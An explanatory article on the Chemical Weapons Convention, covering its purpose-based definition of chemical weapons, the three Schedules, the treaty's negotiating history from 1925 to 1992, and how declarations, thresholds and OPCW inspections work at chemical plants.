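# The general purpose criterion and scheduled chemical lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention

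## How the treaty bans by purpose and inspects by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. Governments began signing it in Paris in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. It binds 193 states, known as states parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out.

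The treaty defines chemical weapons by a general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty also has three lists, called the Schedules, of particular chemicals subject to reporting and inspection. The definition covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet made, while the lists have a few dozen entries. People often mistake the lists for the definition, which causes a good deal of confusion about the treaty. Anyone drafting rules for other technologies with both ordinary and catastrophic uses, such as advanced AI, must also decide whether to ban purposes, police ingredients, or do both.

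### What the states parties promise

In Article I of the treaty, as reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, each state party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, transfer them to anyone, use them, or make military preparations to use them. This rules out retaliation in kind. A state party also may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things. It must destroy its chemical weapons and production facilities, along with any chemical weapons it abandoned on another state party's territory. It may not use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. These agents are unscheduled chemicals whose irritant or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

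Article I names no chemicals. The scope of its obligations depends on how Article II defines "chemical weapons."

### The definition, taken apart

Under Article II, the term "chemical weapon" covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm through the toxicity of those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. The definition applies to these items "together or separately", so an empty shell built to spread poison gas is a chemical weapon by itself, and so is the gas stored in a drum in another building.

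A toxic chemical is any chemical, regardless of its origin or how it is made, whose action on life processes can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals. A precursor is any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. Both definitions are very wide, and neither sets a minimum dose or potency. But they exclude conventional explosives, which kill by blast and fragments rather than by chemical action on life processes. They also exclude a weedkiller that harms only plants, although the treaty's preamble recognises a separate prohibition on herbicides in warfare. The weedkiller could still become a chemical weapon if someone used it against people or animals, according to the OPCW's plain-language guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. Poisons from living things, such as ricin from castor beans, are also chemicals, and both this treaty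 and the separate convention on biological weapons cover them.

Taken alone, that would turn pool cleaner and most of a pharmacy into weapons. The exception prevents this. Toxic chemicals and precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Article II then lists the permitted purposes:

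- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protective purposes, meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with the use of chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The military entry allows an army to burn a poisonous rocket fuel for thrust, for example. The entry is slightly circular because it uses the term "chemical weapons" inside the definition of that term, so which military uses it allows depends mainly on the phrase about toxicity as a method of warfare. The law enforcement entry has caused the most argument because states disagree about which chemicals and situations it covers.

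A holder must therefore intend a permitted purpose, and the chemicals it holds must fit that purpose. Intentions are easy to misstate, and according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a legal overview from the NACWC, the Indian government office that applies the Convention, the second, objective test protects against abuse of the first. A government can call its nerve agent a research material, and a few grams in a laboratory might support that claim, but tonnes of it would not.

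In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), Harvard law professor Abram Chayes and his co-authors Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith tested an imagined stockpile of howitzer shells loaded with a riot control agent against each permitted purpose. Industry, farming and medicine have no use for artillery shells. Protection might justify a small number, to train troops to operate among toxic chemicals, but not a stockpile. They could find no other military use that would not amount to warfare by poison, and no legitimate police use for a howitzer shell. Because the treaty permits no purposes beyond those it lists, the stockpile would count as chemical weapons, and the state would have to declare and destroy it. On their reading, "type" covers how a chemical is packed as well as the chemical itself.

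The treaty's text seems to favour the critics of American officials who held that riot control agents lay outside the definition of chemical weapons altogether. Its definition of a toxic chemical covers those that cause "temporary incapacitation", which includes agents that disable people for a short time.

### Prohibited until a purpose takes it out

Under the Convention, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. Most prohibitions work the other way. A list of illegal drugs, for example, bans the sale of only the substances it names, and anything else stays legal until a legislature adds it. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an April 2018 post on The Trench, the blog of the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, describes the treaty's "default condition" as "prohibition". Because the treaty lists permitted purposes rather than forbidden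 ones, it bans even hostile uses that the drafters failed to foresee.

The ban by purpose matters most for chemicals that do not exist yet. In 2003 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, the independent experts who advise its Director-General, warned that without this breadth the Convention would not cover "chemical warfare agents of novel identity". Pearson quotes the warning in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* (2006) and credits the negotiators with writing the treaty to cover future weapons as well as known ones.

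The reversal defines what counts as a chemical weapon but does not establish who must prove what when one government accuses another. The treaty handles such accusations through separate procedures, which range from requests for clarification to a challenge inspection, an on-site visit that one state party can request anywhere on another's territory.

Under this test, the cylinders of chlorine that a waterworks keeps to disinfect drinking water are not chemical weapons. Chlorine can kill, so it is a toxic chemical, but water treatment is a peaceful purpose and the stock matches the volume of water the plant treats.

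Suppose instead that hundreds of the same cylinders are stored at a military depot that has no water to treat, and the owner still says they are for disinfection. That purpose is permitted, but the exception also requires the quantity to fit the purpose, and here it does not. There may be an innocent explanation, such as leftover stock from a closed factory, but it would have to account for both the amount and the location. Without one, the chlorine meets the definition of a chemical weapon even though nobody has found a plan to use it.

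In the last case, someone has put chlorine into a shell built to release it over people. This serves no permitted purpose, so the chlorine and the shell are each a chemical weapon even before anyone fires the shell. A chemist with a sample from each case could not tell the lawful one from the others, because the chlorine is identical.

### The three Schedules

Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, which are called Schedules. The treaty's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the Schedules and sets out the criteria for placing a chemical on each one. States parties weigh these criteria, which "shall be taken into account" under the Annex, so meeting one of them does not automatically put a chemical on a list.

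Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been chemical weapons or have a high potential to become them, and that have little or no use for permitted purposes. Being structurally close to a chemical already on Schedule 1, or being a precursor in the last stage of making one, can also count towards listing. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, because they are toxic themselves or important in making other listed chemicals, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been weapons, or pose some risk of becoming weapons or being used to make them, but that industry may make in bulk. The drafters also used a weaker verb for each successive schedule. A chemical may qualify for Schedule 1 if its properties "would" enable its use as a weapon, for Schedule 2 if they "could", and for Schedule 3 if they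 "might".

The examples in the table come from Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2023 chapter by two members of the OPCW's staff.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the treaty's purpose | High | Significant | Some |
| Use for permitted purposes | Little or none | Not in large commercial quantities | Possibly in large commercial quantities |
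| Familiar examples | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) |

The Schedules sort chemicals by both danger and commercial use, so their numbers are not a ranking of deadliness. Phosgene was one of the deadliest chemical weapons of the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because plastics makers need it in large quantities. Heavy commercial use tends to place a chemical under lighter controls or keep it off the lists entirely. Zanders says chlorine is unlisted because the world makes, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much for any workable system of inspection. He adds that no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected it to return as a weapon.

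### Scheduled does not mean banned

The Schedules list chemicals for verification, but the most common misreading of the Convention treats them as a definition of chemical weapons. In Article II, a parenthetical sentence after the definition of a toxic chemical explains that, "For the purpose of implementing this Convention", the Schedules list those toxic chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures". A matching parenthesis follows the definition of a precursor. Governments therefore use the lists to determine what to report, and inspectors use them to determine where to go. The Annex states directly that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

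The misreading appears even in official material. In a list of questions and answers for Indian companies, the NACWC describes Schedule 1 chemicals as "Chemical Weapons", Schedule 2 as their precursors and Schedule 3 as dual-use chemicals. This may do little harm as a rough guide for a factory manager, but it is legally wrong. Schedule 1 includes precursors, Schedule 2 includes toxic agents, and being on any of the lists does not by itself make a substance a weapon. A laboratory may hold a little sarin to test gas masks or develop an antidote. The treaty also waives the usual 30 days' notice for tiny shipments of saxitoxin, a natural poison on Schedule 1, for medical or diagnostic purposes.

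The opposite error, assuming that any unscheduled chemical is allowed, is more dangerous. A government that believed this could fill shells with chlorine and claim to be within the law. Zanders observes that Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, and that this influences some of its positions, including on chlorine.

Listing a chemical does, however, add duties and a few outright bans to the general prohibition, which applies whether or not a chemical is listed. As Rautenbach and Kumar explain, a state party may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to a state outside the Convention for any purpose, and the same ban covers Schedule 2 chemicals apart from some low-concentration products and packaged consumer goods. Schedule 1 chemicals may move between states parties only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A chemical on any Schedule also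 cannot qualify as a riot control agent.

### Purposes, outcomes and inputs

Scholars of regulation usually sort rules by whether they specify means or ends. In legal scholar Cary Coglianese's scheme, a means-based rule requires someone to take or avoid an action, and an ends-based rule requires someone to achieve or avoid a result. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 report from the US National Academies, makes the same distinction and notes that regulators often combine the two. Describing the Convention requires slightly different terms, because its central ban depends on intention.

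A purpose-based ban depends on what someone intends to use a thing for. An outcome-based ban depends on a result or capability, regardless of intent or method. An input-based rule applies when a measurable input exceeds a threshold, such as a given quantity of a listed chemical or, in some AI rules, a given amount of computing power used to train a model.

The general purpose criterion bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. If a railway tanker ruptures and its chlorine kills people living beside the line, nobody has used a chemical weapon, though the deaths would breach an outcome-based ban on mass poisoning. A gas shell stored in a bunker breaches the Convention even if it has never hurt anyone. The Schedules provide the treaty's input-based rules, under which declarations and routine inspections depend mainly on which chemicals a site handles and how much.

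A purpose-based ban still applies when someone swaps one poison for another, but inspectors cannot observe a purpose. They can count drums of a listed chemical, but a list is always incomplete. The Scientific Advisory Board acknowledged this in 2003. In the passage that Pearson quotes, the Board called the line between scheduled and unscheduled chemicals "a regulatory matter" and wrote that some dangerous chemicals would remain unscheduled wherever anyone drew it. The Board accepted a certain degree of risk to keep verification "acceptable, feasible, and affordable". The test of types and quantities partly connects the two approaches by tying a hidden intention to things that inspectors can see and weigh.

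### Who applies the two halves

The OPCW has three organs. Its principal organ, the Conference of the States Parties, brings all 193 members together every year. The Conference elects the 41 states of the Executive Council, which serve two-year terms and oversee the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects industrial and military sites. The Conference appoints the Director-General, who leads the Secretariat, on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. A decision published by the OPCW (2025) gave the post to Sabrina Dallafior Matter, a Swiss diplomat, from 25 July 2026.

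These bodies are under political and financial pressure. Russia lost its Council seat in 2023 and again failed to regain it in November 2026, when it received 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, 2026). TASS also reported that Dallafior told the Conference that week that members had not paid about 20 million euros, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, and that the Secretariat's divisions had been told to pause operational activities from 1 December.

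Even a fully funded Secretariat would monitor only some of the chemicals the Convention covers. Julian Perry Robinson, a chemical weapons scholar at the University of Sussex, told a British parliamentary committee in 2000 that the Secretariat focused only on the 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals then in the Schedules. That is a slight overstatement, since plants that make large amounts of certain unlisted organic chemicals must also be declared, but his main point holds. Article VI obliges each state party to ensure that people on its territory make, keep and use toxic chemicals, listed or not, only for permitted purposes. Everyday application of the general purpose criterion therefore falls mainly to national authorities, the offices that governments set up to carry out the Convention at home. Pearson found in 2006 that analysts had long recognised the importance of this task, but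 that relatively little attention had gone to how to do it.

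## Writing the two-part design, 1925 to 1992

Diplomats worked out the purpose test in the early 1930s, some sixty years before the Convention, because they wanted to stop states from preparing for gas warfare in peacetime as well as from waging it. The lists date from the 1980s, when governments were arguing over which chemical plants inspectors should visit and what inspectors should look for there.

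### Why the Geneva Protocol bans only use

The Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925, prohibits warfare with "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It also bans bacteriological warfare, but leaves states free to make and store all these weapons. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that the Protocol is legally a contract. The parties' promises were to one another, so a state attacked with gas could respond with gas, and the parties had no obligations under it to states outside the agreement.

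The delegates had come to Geneva to regulate the arms trade. In May the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed that they also ban the export of poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". His wording already contained a purpose test, but customs officers would have had to apply it to ordinary cargo. Scientists told the conference's military committee that peacetime industry used every material needed for chemical warfare. One of them, Professor Mayer of the Collège de France, saw "very little difference" between making medicines and making war poisons, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). The French delegate thought a treaty might at best stop the sale of filled gas shells, but never the sale of the chemicals themselves.

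An export ban also looked unfair, because only countries with a chemical industry would still be able to arm themselves with gas. The committee's rapporteur called it an "illusory method", and the conference banned the use of gas instead.

Experts at the Washington naval conference had already rejected two other ways of setting limits. In their report of January 1922, which The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reproduces, they concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of particular gases, since industry was using several of them in growing amounts, and that limits could not be based on the kinds of gas or their effects on people. They wanted to protect cities from gas but leave armies free to use it against each other. The American delegation, citing public opinion, overruled its own experts and secured a general ban on use. The treaty containing the ban never took effect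 because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol adopted its wording.

A ban on use can work with a loose definition, because an army that fires gas at its enemy makes the gas's purpose clear. The loose definition still led to disputes over whether tear gas was banned.

### "Other gases" or "similar" ones

The English text of the Protocol covers "other gases" without saying which. The French text has "similaires", which a lawyer could take to mean only gases that resemble the asphyxiating and poisonous ones. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the later negotiations written for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the dispute over this difference to December 1930, when Britain raised the problem.

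It became serious in the 1960s, when American forces in Vietnam used large amounts of tear gas, some of it against tunnels and bunkers, and sprayed herbicides on forests and crops. The United States, which had not yet joined the Protocol, and Australia argued that these substances were not chemical weapons. In 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition that included them, by 80 votes to 3. The vote did little to settle the law because 36 states abstained, including most Western states.

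Defenders of the American position pointed out that police forces and farmers everywhere held these chemicals, which made a ban on military use hard to enforce. They also argued that tear gas could reduce casualties, even among the enemy. Their opponents replied that no clear line separated irritants from other agents, and that armies did not use tear gas as the police did. Soldiers used it to drive people into the open and then attacked them. That reply is hard to answer, and it depends on how soldiers used the gas rather than which gas they used.

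The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975 but still allowed its forces to use some chemicals, such as tear gas in rescue operations and herbicides around its bases. Article I of the Convention eventually addressed the military use of tear gas in a separate promise.

### From use to possession

By the late 1920s, diplomats had concluded that they could not prevent chemical warfare without banning preparations for it, according to slides on a century of chemical weapons (The Trench, 2015). This raised the same problem that had defeated the export ban, because a ban on possession has to distinguish the chemicals a state keeps for weapons from those it keeps for industry.

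A May 1932 report by a special commission of the League of Nations' disarmament conference contained the foundations of the general purpose criterion. The conference's draft treaty then set out the whole idea for the first time, according to The Trench. In March 1933, Britain submitted a draft that forbade states to develop chemical weapons at any time but let them retaliate with gas. Its definition covered tear gas and incendiary devices. The conference broke up in January 1936 without a treaty.

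The idea became binding law through the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. Article I bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective, preventive or other peaceful justification. It names no diseases. A vaccine maker may keep a culture of anthrax, but a government would struggle to justify holding tonnes of it. Perry Robinson wrote in his evidence to the British parliamentary committee, *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, that the chemical negotiators copied their criterion from this treaty.

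They did not copy its enforcement, because it had very little. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or lodge a complaint, but the treaty does not provide for inspectors. Britain and the United States had argued that biological weapons were too unpredictable to have much military value, so a state that cheated would gain little and the treaty did not need intrusive checks. They wanted to deal with chemical weapons separately and later. The Soviet Union and its allies held out for a single treaty covering both until March 1971.

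Bernauer doubts the official reasoning. He suspects that generals thought chemical weapons useful and were reluctant to give them up, which would also explain why governments found verification so much harder for chemical weapons. Whatever the reason, the lack of verification measures caused problems for the treaty. Perry Robinson writes that by the mid-1980s persuasive evidence of Soviet violations was accumulating, and some officials in the Reagan administration were increasingly attracted to abandoning the treaty. Its members did not agree to negotiate on possible verification measures until 1994.

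### Drafts and counter-drafts

The chemical talks continued in Geneva in the body now called the Conference on Disarmament. Three drafts from the 1970s show how hard it was to combine a broad ban with effective verification.

The Soviet Union and its allies modelled their 1972 draft on the biological weapons treaty. It banned all chemical weapons but relied on consultations and the UN Security Council to deal with cheating, an enforcement method most Western governments refused to accept. Britain's 1976 draft instead provided for on-site inspections, but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

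Japan's draft of 1974 tied the scope of the ban to verification. States would at first prohibit identified chemicals and leave others out until they had agreed on how to verify them. An annex could either list the chemicals that were temporarily exempt, which states would shorten over time, or list the chemicals that no state might exempt, which they would lengthen. Either way, the treaty would begin as a partial ban and become a complete one. Until then, some poisons would remain legal weapons for as long as inspectors had no good method of looking for them.

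The United States and the Soviet Union held bilateral talks from 1976 to 1980 and reported jointly to the Geneva conference in 1979 and 1980. They agreed that the treaty should be comprehensive, which in Bernauer's judgement seemed to end the attempts at a partial ban. They disagreed about inspections. The Soviet Union accepted that one state could request a visit to another's territory but insisted that the other could refuse. The talks stopped in 1980 as relations worsened.

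In April 1984 the United States submitted a full draft treaty, and the conference used its structure for the "rolling text", a joint draft with brackets around the disputed passages. The American draft contained an "open invitation" to inspect government facilities at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Inspections of private sites could be refused, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Soviet diplomats objected that American companies could avoid inspection while state-owned industry could not, and in 1986 the United States extended the invitation to any facility that supplied goods or services to a government. The deadlock ended in August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections at short notice.

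### The alternatives to a purpose test

The negotiators did not adopt a closed list of banned agents, although it would have been the easiest rule to write and to check. Perry Robinson gives two reasons. Many of the chemicals have peaceful uses, so states could ban only certain applications of them. A bare list could also fall behind the science, and so might have "locked the control regime into the technology of its birth-time".

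Peaceful uses are the weaker argument for the general purpose criterion, since states could have drawn up a short list of nerve gases and other agents with almost no civilian use. The stronger argument is that no list can include a chemical known only inside a secret laboratory. Pearson credits the negotiators with closing this gap. The risk was real, because Soviet chemists were developing new nerve agents during the talks.

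A toxicity cut-off would have avoided the need for names. Under such a rule, any chemical deadlier than a set dose counts as a weapon, whoever invents it. The Americans and Soviets had proposed dividing toxic chemicals into "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful" according to the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, and the rolling text still contained these classes in 1989. Delegations never quite offered toxicity as a replacement for purpose, and the text used the two together. The difficulties that Bernauer records nonetheless suggest why toxicity could not have carried the definition alone:

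- Laboratories measured toxicity in different ways, so states first had to agree on standard tests.
- Delegates noted that they might have to move the threshold for the deadliest class to bring in mustard gas, one of the best-known chemical weapons of all.
- Some agents disable people without killing them, and delegations disagreed on whether a toxicity value could define these at all.
- In a binary weapon, two chemicals mix on the way to the target and form the poison there. Bernauer thought that future versions might use ingredients of low toxicity with wide commercial uses, and that states would then have to fall back on the purpose criterion.

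The Soviet bloc wanted the definition to mention binary weapons explicitly, chiefly because the United States was building them. The United States insisted that the general wording already covered them. China complained that the draft did not adequately reflect the purpose criterion and wanted the treaty to use the term "chemical warfare agents", but no other delegation supported it.

A veteran of the talks, writing on the British foreign ministry's blog, counts the criterion among the negotiators' key achievements (FCDO, 2022). The rejected alternatives support this judgment, though participants tend to think well of their own work.

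### What governments and companies wanted from lists

The purpose test was too general for inspectors to use in choosing which factories to visit. In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three groups by the risk they posed to the treaty, taking account of whether anyone had used them as weapons or might do so. Each group would have its own rules for declarations and verification. The conference discussed the plan in 1986 and adopted its basic approach, which became the three Schedules.

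Lists also made the treaty easier to keep up to date. Bernauer points out that states could add a chemical to a Schedule more easily than they could amend Article II. Because the ban did not depend on the lists, a slow or contested update would leave a gap in inspection but would not make a new poison legal.

The chemical industry took an interest only once a treaty seemed likely. In October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals, announced its support. It also asked for protection of confidential information and opposed any expansion of the planned checks on industry, arguing that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions.

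Companies feared that inspectors would take process designs, production plans and customers' names, and that this information would reach competitors. Inspectors with a mandate to look for prohibited purposes could have visited any site and asked about anything. A list with quantity thresholds limited this exposure, because a firm could look up its products, compare its output with the threshold and know in advance whether it had to give the inspectors any data.

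The draft annex on confidentiality covered military as well as commercial information, and it required inspectors to use the least intrusive means necessary. A host could point out equipment or documents that it considered sensitive and irrelevant to the visit. Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Yugoslavia worried more about challenge inspections, which a hostile state might request to spy on or embarrass them. Some delegations, including Sweden's, thought the problem of confidentiality had been exaggerated, since inspectors could simply limit their requests to what they needed.

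West Germany proposed that inspectors make short-notice checks at chemical plants on their own initiative, and that the Secretariat be allowed to query the data that states submitted. The proposal on data reportedly met resistance because it meant closer monitoring of Schedule 3 chemicals. Delegations also could not agree on how much verification was enough. They accepted in principle that the system should catch militarily significant violations, but Bernauer doubted that they would ever agree on a figure for military significance, because it depended on a country's location and on whom it feared.

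### The wording of 1992

As late as 1989 the text was unclear about how the lists related to the definition. The definition of a toxic chemical referred to the Annex on Chemicals and, in Bernauer's paraphrase, stated that toxic chemicals "are listed" there. A careless reader could have concluded that a chemical missing from the Annex was not a toxic chemical under the treaty.

The drafters had closed that opening by 22 June 1992, the date of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The draft defines a toxic chemical as broadly as the treaty does, without toxicity classes. A sentence in parentheses after the definition describes the chemicals in the Schedules as those "identified for monitoring", and the definition of a precursor has a matching sentence.

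In the Conference on Disarmament's revised *Draft Convention* (1992), dated 10 August, both sentences refer instead to chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures", the phrase that remains in the treaty. The two definitions are otherwise identical to the June versions, so the change did not affect the scope of the ban. Nor did it end the lists' power to define chemical weapons, because the June wording had already confined the Schedules to a practical role.

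The drafters may only have been making the wording more accurate. Elsewhere in both versions, "monitoring" refers to watching storage and destruction sites with instruments, and most listed chemicals would never be watched that closely. "Verification measures" better describes a system that also includes paperwork and occasional visits.

Although the wording was clear, Perry Robinson feared that governments would take the purpose criterion too lightly, because the danger it guards against did not seem immediate. He considered Britain's national authority better than any other at applying the criterion, yet the authority's annual report for 1998 did not expressly mention the criterion.

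## How the lists work in a chemical plant

Officials who carry out the Convention spend most of their time collecting companies' figures on chemicals and arranging inspections. They rarely have to decide what a chemical is for. Article VI allows companies to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, each state party must declare certain chemicals and plants every year and open some of the plants to inspection.

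### From the company to The Hague

A declaration starts with information from whoever handles the chemical. British law requires companies, universities and individuals working with certain toxic chemicals to give the government information on request and to admit OPCW inspectors. Anyone who makes, holds or uses the most toxic ones also needs a licence. The British national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

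A company with a Schedule 2 plant has to report the plant's owner, address, building, main activities and production capacity. For each chemical above the threshold, it reports how much the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year. It must also state the purpose. If it uses the chemical on site, it specifies the types of product. If it sells the chemical domestically, it reports whether the buyer is another manufacturer or a trader, and if it exports the chemical directly, it names the countries. Officials can compare the stated purpose with the quantities, which makes this the part of the routine paperwork that comes closest to the general purpose criterion.

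A Schedule 3 producer also states its purposes, but reports its output only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

The national authority combines these reports and adds national totals, including imports and exports for each partner country. It sends the OPCW a declaration on the past year within 90 days of the year's end. It must also send a forecast for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites at least 60 days before the next year begins. If a company later plans extra activity, the state must declare it at least five days before the activity starts. The UK government reported that Britain submitted its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its 2026 forecast for these sites on 23 September 2025.

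The Secretariat can check one state's trade declarations against another's, since the exporting and importing states both report the same shipment. The two amounts often differ for mundane reasons. According to a guide published by the World Trade Organization, states had no common understanding of "import" and "export", so in 2008 the Conference defined an import, for declarations only, as the physical movement of a scheduled chemical into a state's territory from another state.

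Other governments can ask the Secretariat for a list of declared sites. They can learn the name and address of a Schedule 2 site and which listed chemical it handles, but not how much it makes. This protects some of the commercial information that companies worried about during the negotiations.

### The thresholds

The treaty's Verification Annex sets the amounts that trigger a declaration or an inspection. The table draws on the separate rules for Schedule 1 and on three parts of the Annex from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site: *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*. All amounts are per year.

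| Category | Activity that counts | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | All facilities except laboratories making under 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | Production, processing or consumption | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other | Production, processing or consumption | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
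| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals, site total | Production by synthesis | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| One unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | Over 30 tonnes at one plant | Over 200 tonnes at one plant |

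Part A of Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors. The inspection thresholds for Schedule 2 are exactly ten times the declaration thresholds. For Schedule 3 the ratio is less than seven, and for a site's total of unscheduled organic chemicals the two thresholds are the same. In *Thresholds*, India's National Authority CWC gives companies the Schedule 2 ratio as a general rule.

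A state party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Most production for permitted purposes has to take place at a single small-scale facility. The treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website allows one further facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kg a year each for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

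The one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals is a prohibition in its own right. A government with a tonne and a half of sarin would be in breach even if it could show a permitted purpose for all of it. For chemicals on the other two Schedules, crossing a threshold only leads to further declarations and possibly an inspection.

### Choosing a plant and going in

The Secretariat chooses which plants to inspect, selecting Schedule 2 sites by risk, and must keep the exact timing unpredictable. A newly declared site above the inspection threshold gets an initial visit within a year. During that visit, inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, how much it could make and how readily it could switch to producing or filling toxic chemicals. The assessment influences how often inspectors return and how closely they look.

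The Secretariat randomly selects which Schedule 3 sites and which plants making unscheduled organic chemicals to inspect, weighting the selection by geography and by what it knows about each site. Each set of rules allows at most two inspections of a site per year.

The Secretariat gives a state at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 2 site, and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. For the less dangerous categories, Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, the Secretariat must give 120 hours' notice, and the inspectors must finish within 24 hours unless the host agrees to an extension.

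At a Schedule 2 site, the inspectors concentrate on the declared plant. They may look at the places where raw materials arrive, the pipes, the outside of the reaction vessels, the storage areas and the waste treatment. They have a right to see records, as appropriate, and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Their particular aims are to confirm that:

- the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, unless the treaty's separate rules for these allow them;
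- the amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals match the declaration;
- nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to prohibited activities.

At Schedule 3 sites and plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, inspectors check that activities match the declaration and that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present. They may see records only if they and the host agree that this would help, and sampling is optional. The annex does not list checking for diversion to prohibited activities among the aims of these inspections, which is a significant limit for Schedule 3 chemicals because industry may make them in bulk.

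Before leaving, the team discusses its preliminary findings with the host and hands them over in writing. It then prepares a confidential, factual report, to which the state can attach comments. If the report leaves something uncertain, the Director-General asks the state to explain. Governments in the Executive Council, not the inspectors, decide whether the facts amount to a breach.

### One plant, two products

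A plant might make 12 tonnes a year of a precursor listed in part B of Schedule 2, selling most of it to a textile company and using the rest in its own products. The company must report this output because it exceeds one tonne, and the OPCW may inspect the site because the output also exceeds ten tonnes. The state includes the plant in its annual declarations, and the first inspectors arrive within a year of the first declaration.

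Suppose the records show that the company sold 8 tonnes to the textile company, consumed 3 and has 1 in storage. The total matches the declared 12, and the inspectors can compare the figures with invoices and what they see on site. If the storage tank were empty, a tonne would be missing. A leak, a spoiled batch or a clerical error could explain it, but the company would have to show which. The inspectors can find such a gap without knowing the company's intent. However, matching figures would not prove an innocent purpose, because the records cannot show what the textile company did with its 8 tonnes.

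If production fell to 4 tonnes this year, the plant would stay open to inspection for some time, because the Schedule 2 thresholds apply to output in any of the previous three calendar years and to output planned for the next.

If the same plant made an unscheduled organic chemical instead, and the company made no other organic chemicals, the 12 tonnes would be far below every threshold for unscheduled chemicals. The treaty would no longer require a declaration, and the OPCW would have no right to a routine visit.

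If the product is toxic or a precursor, the general purpose criterion still applies to it. The state must enforce that rule on its territory and respond if another government raises a concern. It can also impose its own reporting rules, and it can prosecute the owners if they are making a weapon. Any state party can request a challenge inspection, which does not depend on the Schedules. But because there are no routine inspections, the OPCW will not inspect the plant unless someone first becomes suspicious.

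If the same plant made 250 tonnes of the unscheduled product, it would again have to be declared and could be inspected. The declaration would give the site's address, its main activities, the approximate number of plants and a range for total production, but it would not have to name the chemical. Inspectors would check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals, so nobody would routinely ask whether the product itself served a permitted purpose.

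### Inspecting for what a plant could make

Inspectors visit plants that make unscheduled chemicals because of the plants' equipment rather than their products. A UK government guide to OPCW inspections (2016) explains that the "versatile production capabilities" of these plants make them relevant. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a proposed rule for American companies, similarly says that the plants are declared to identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or precursors.

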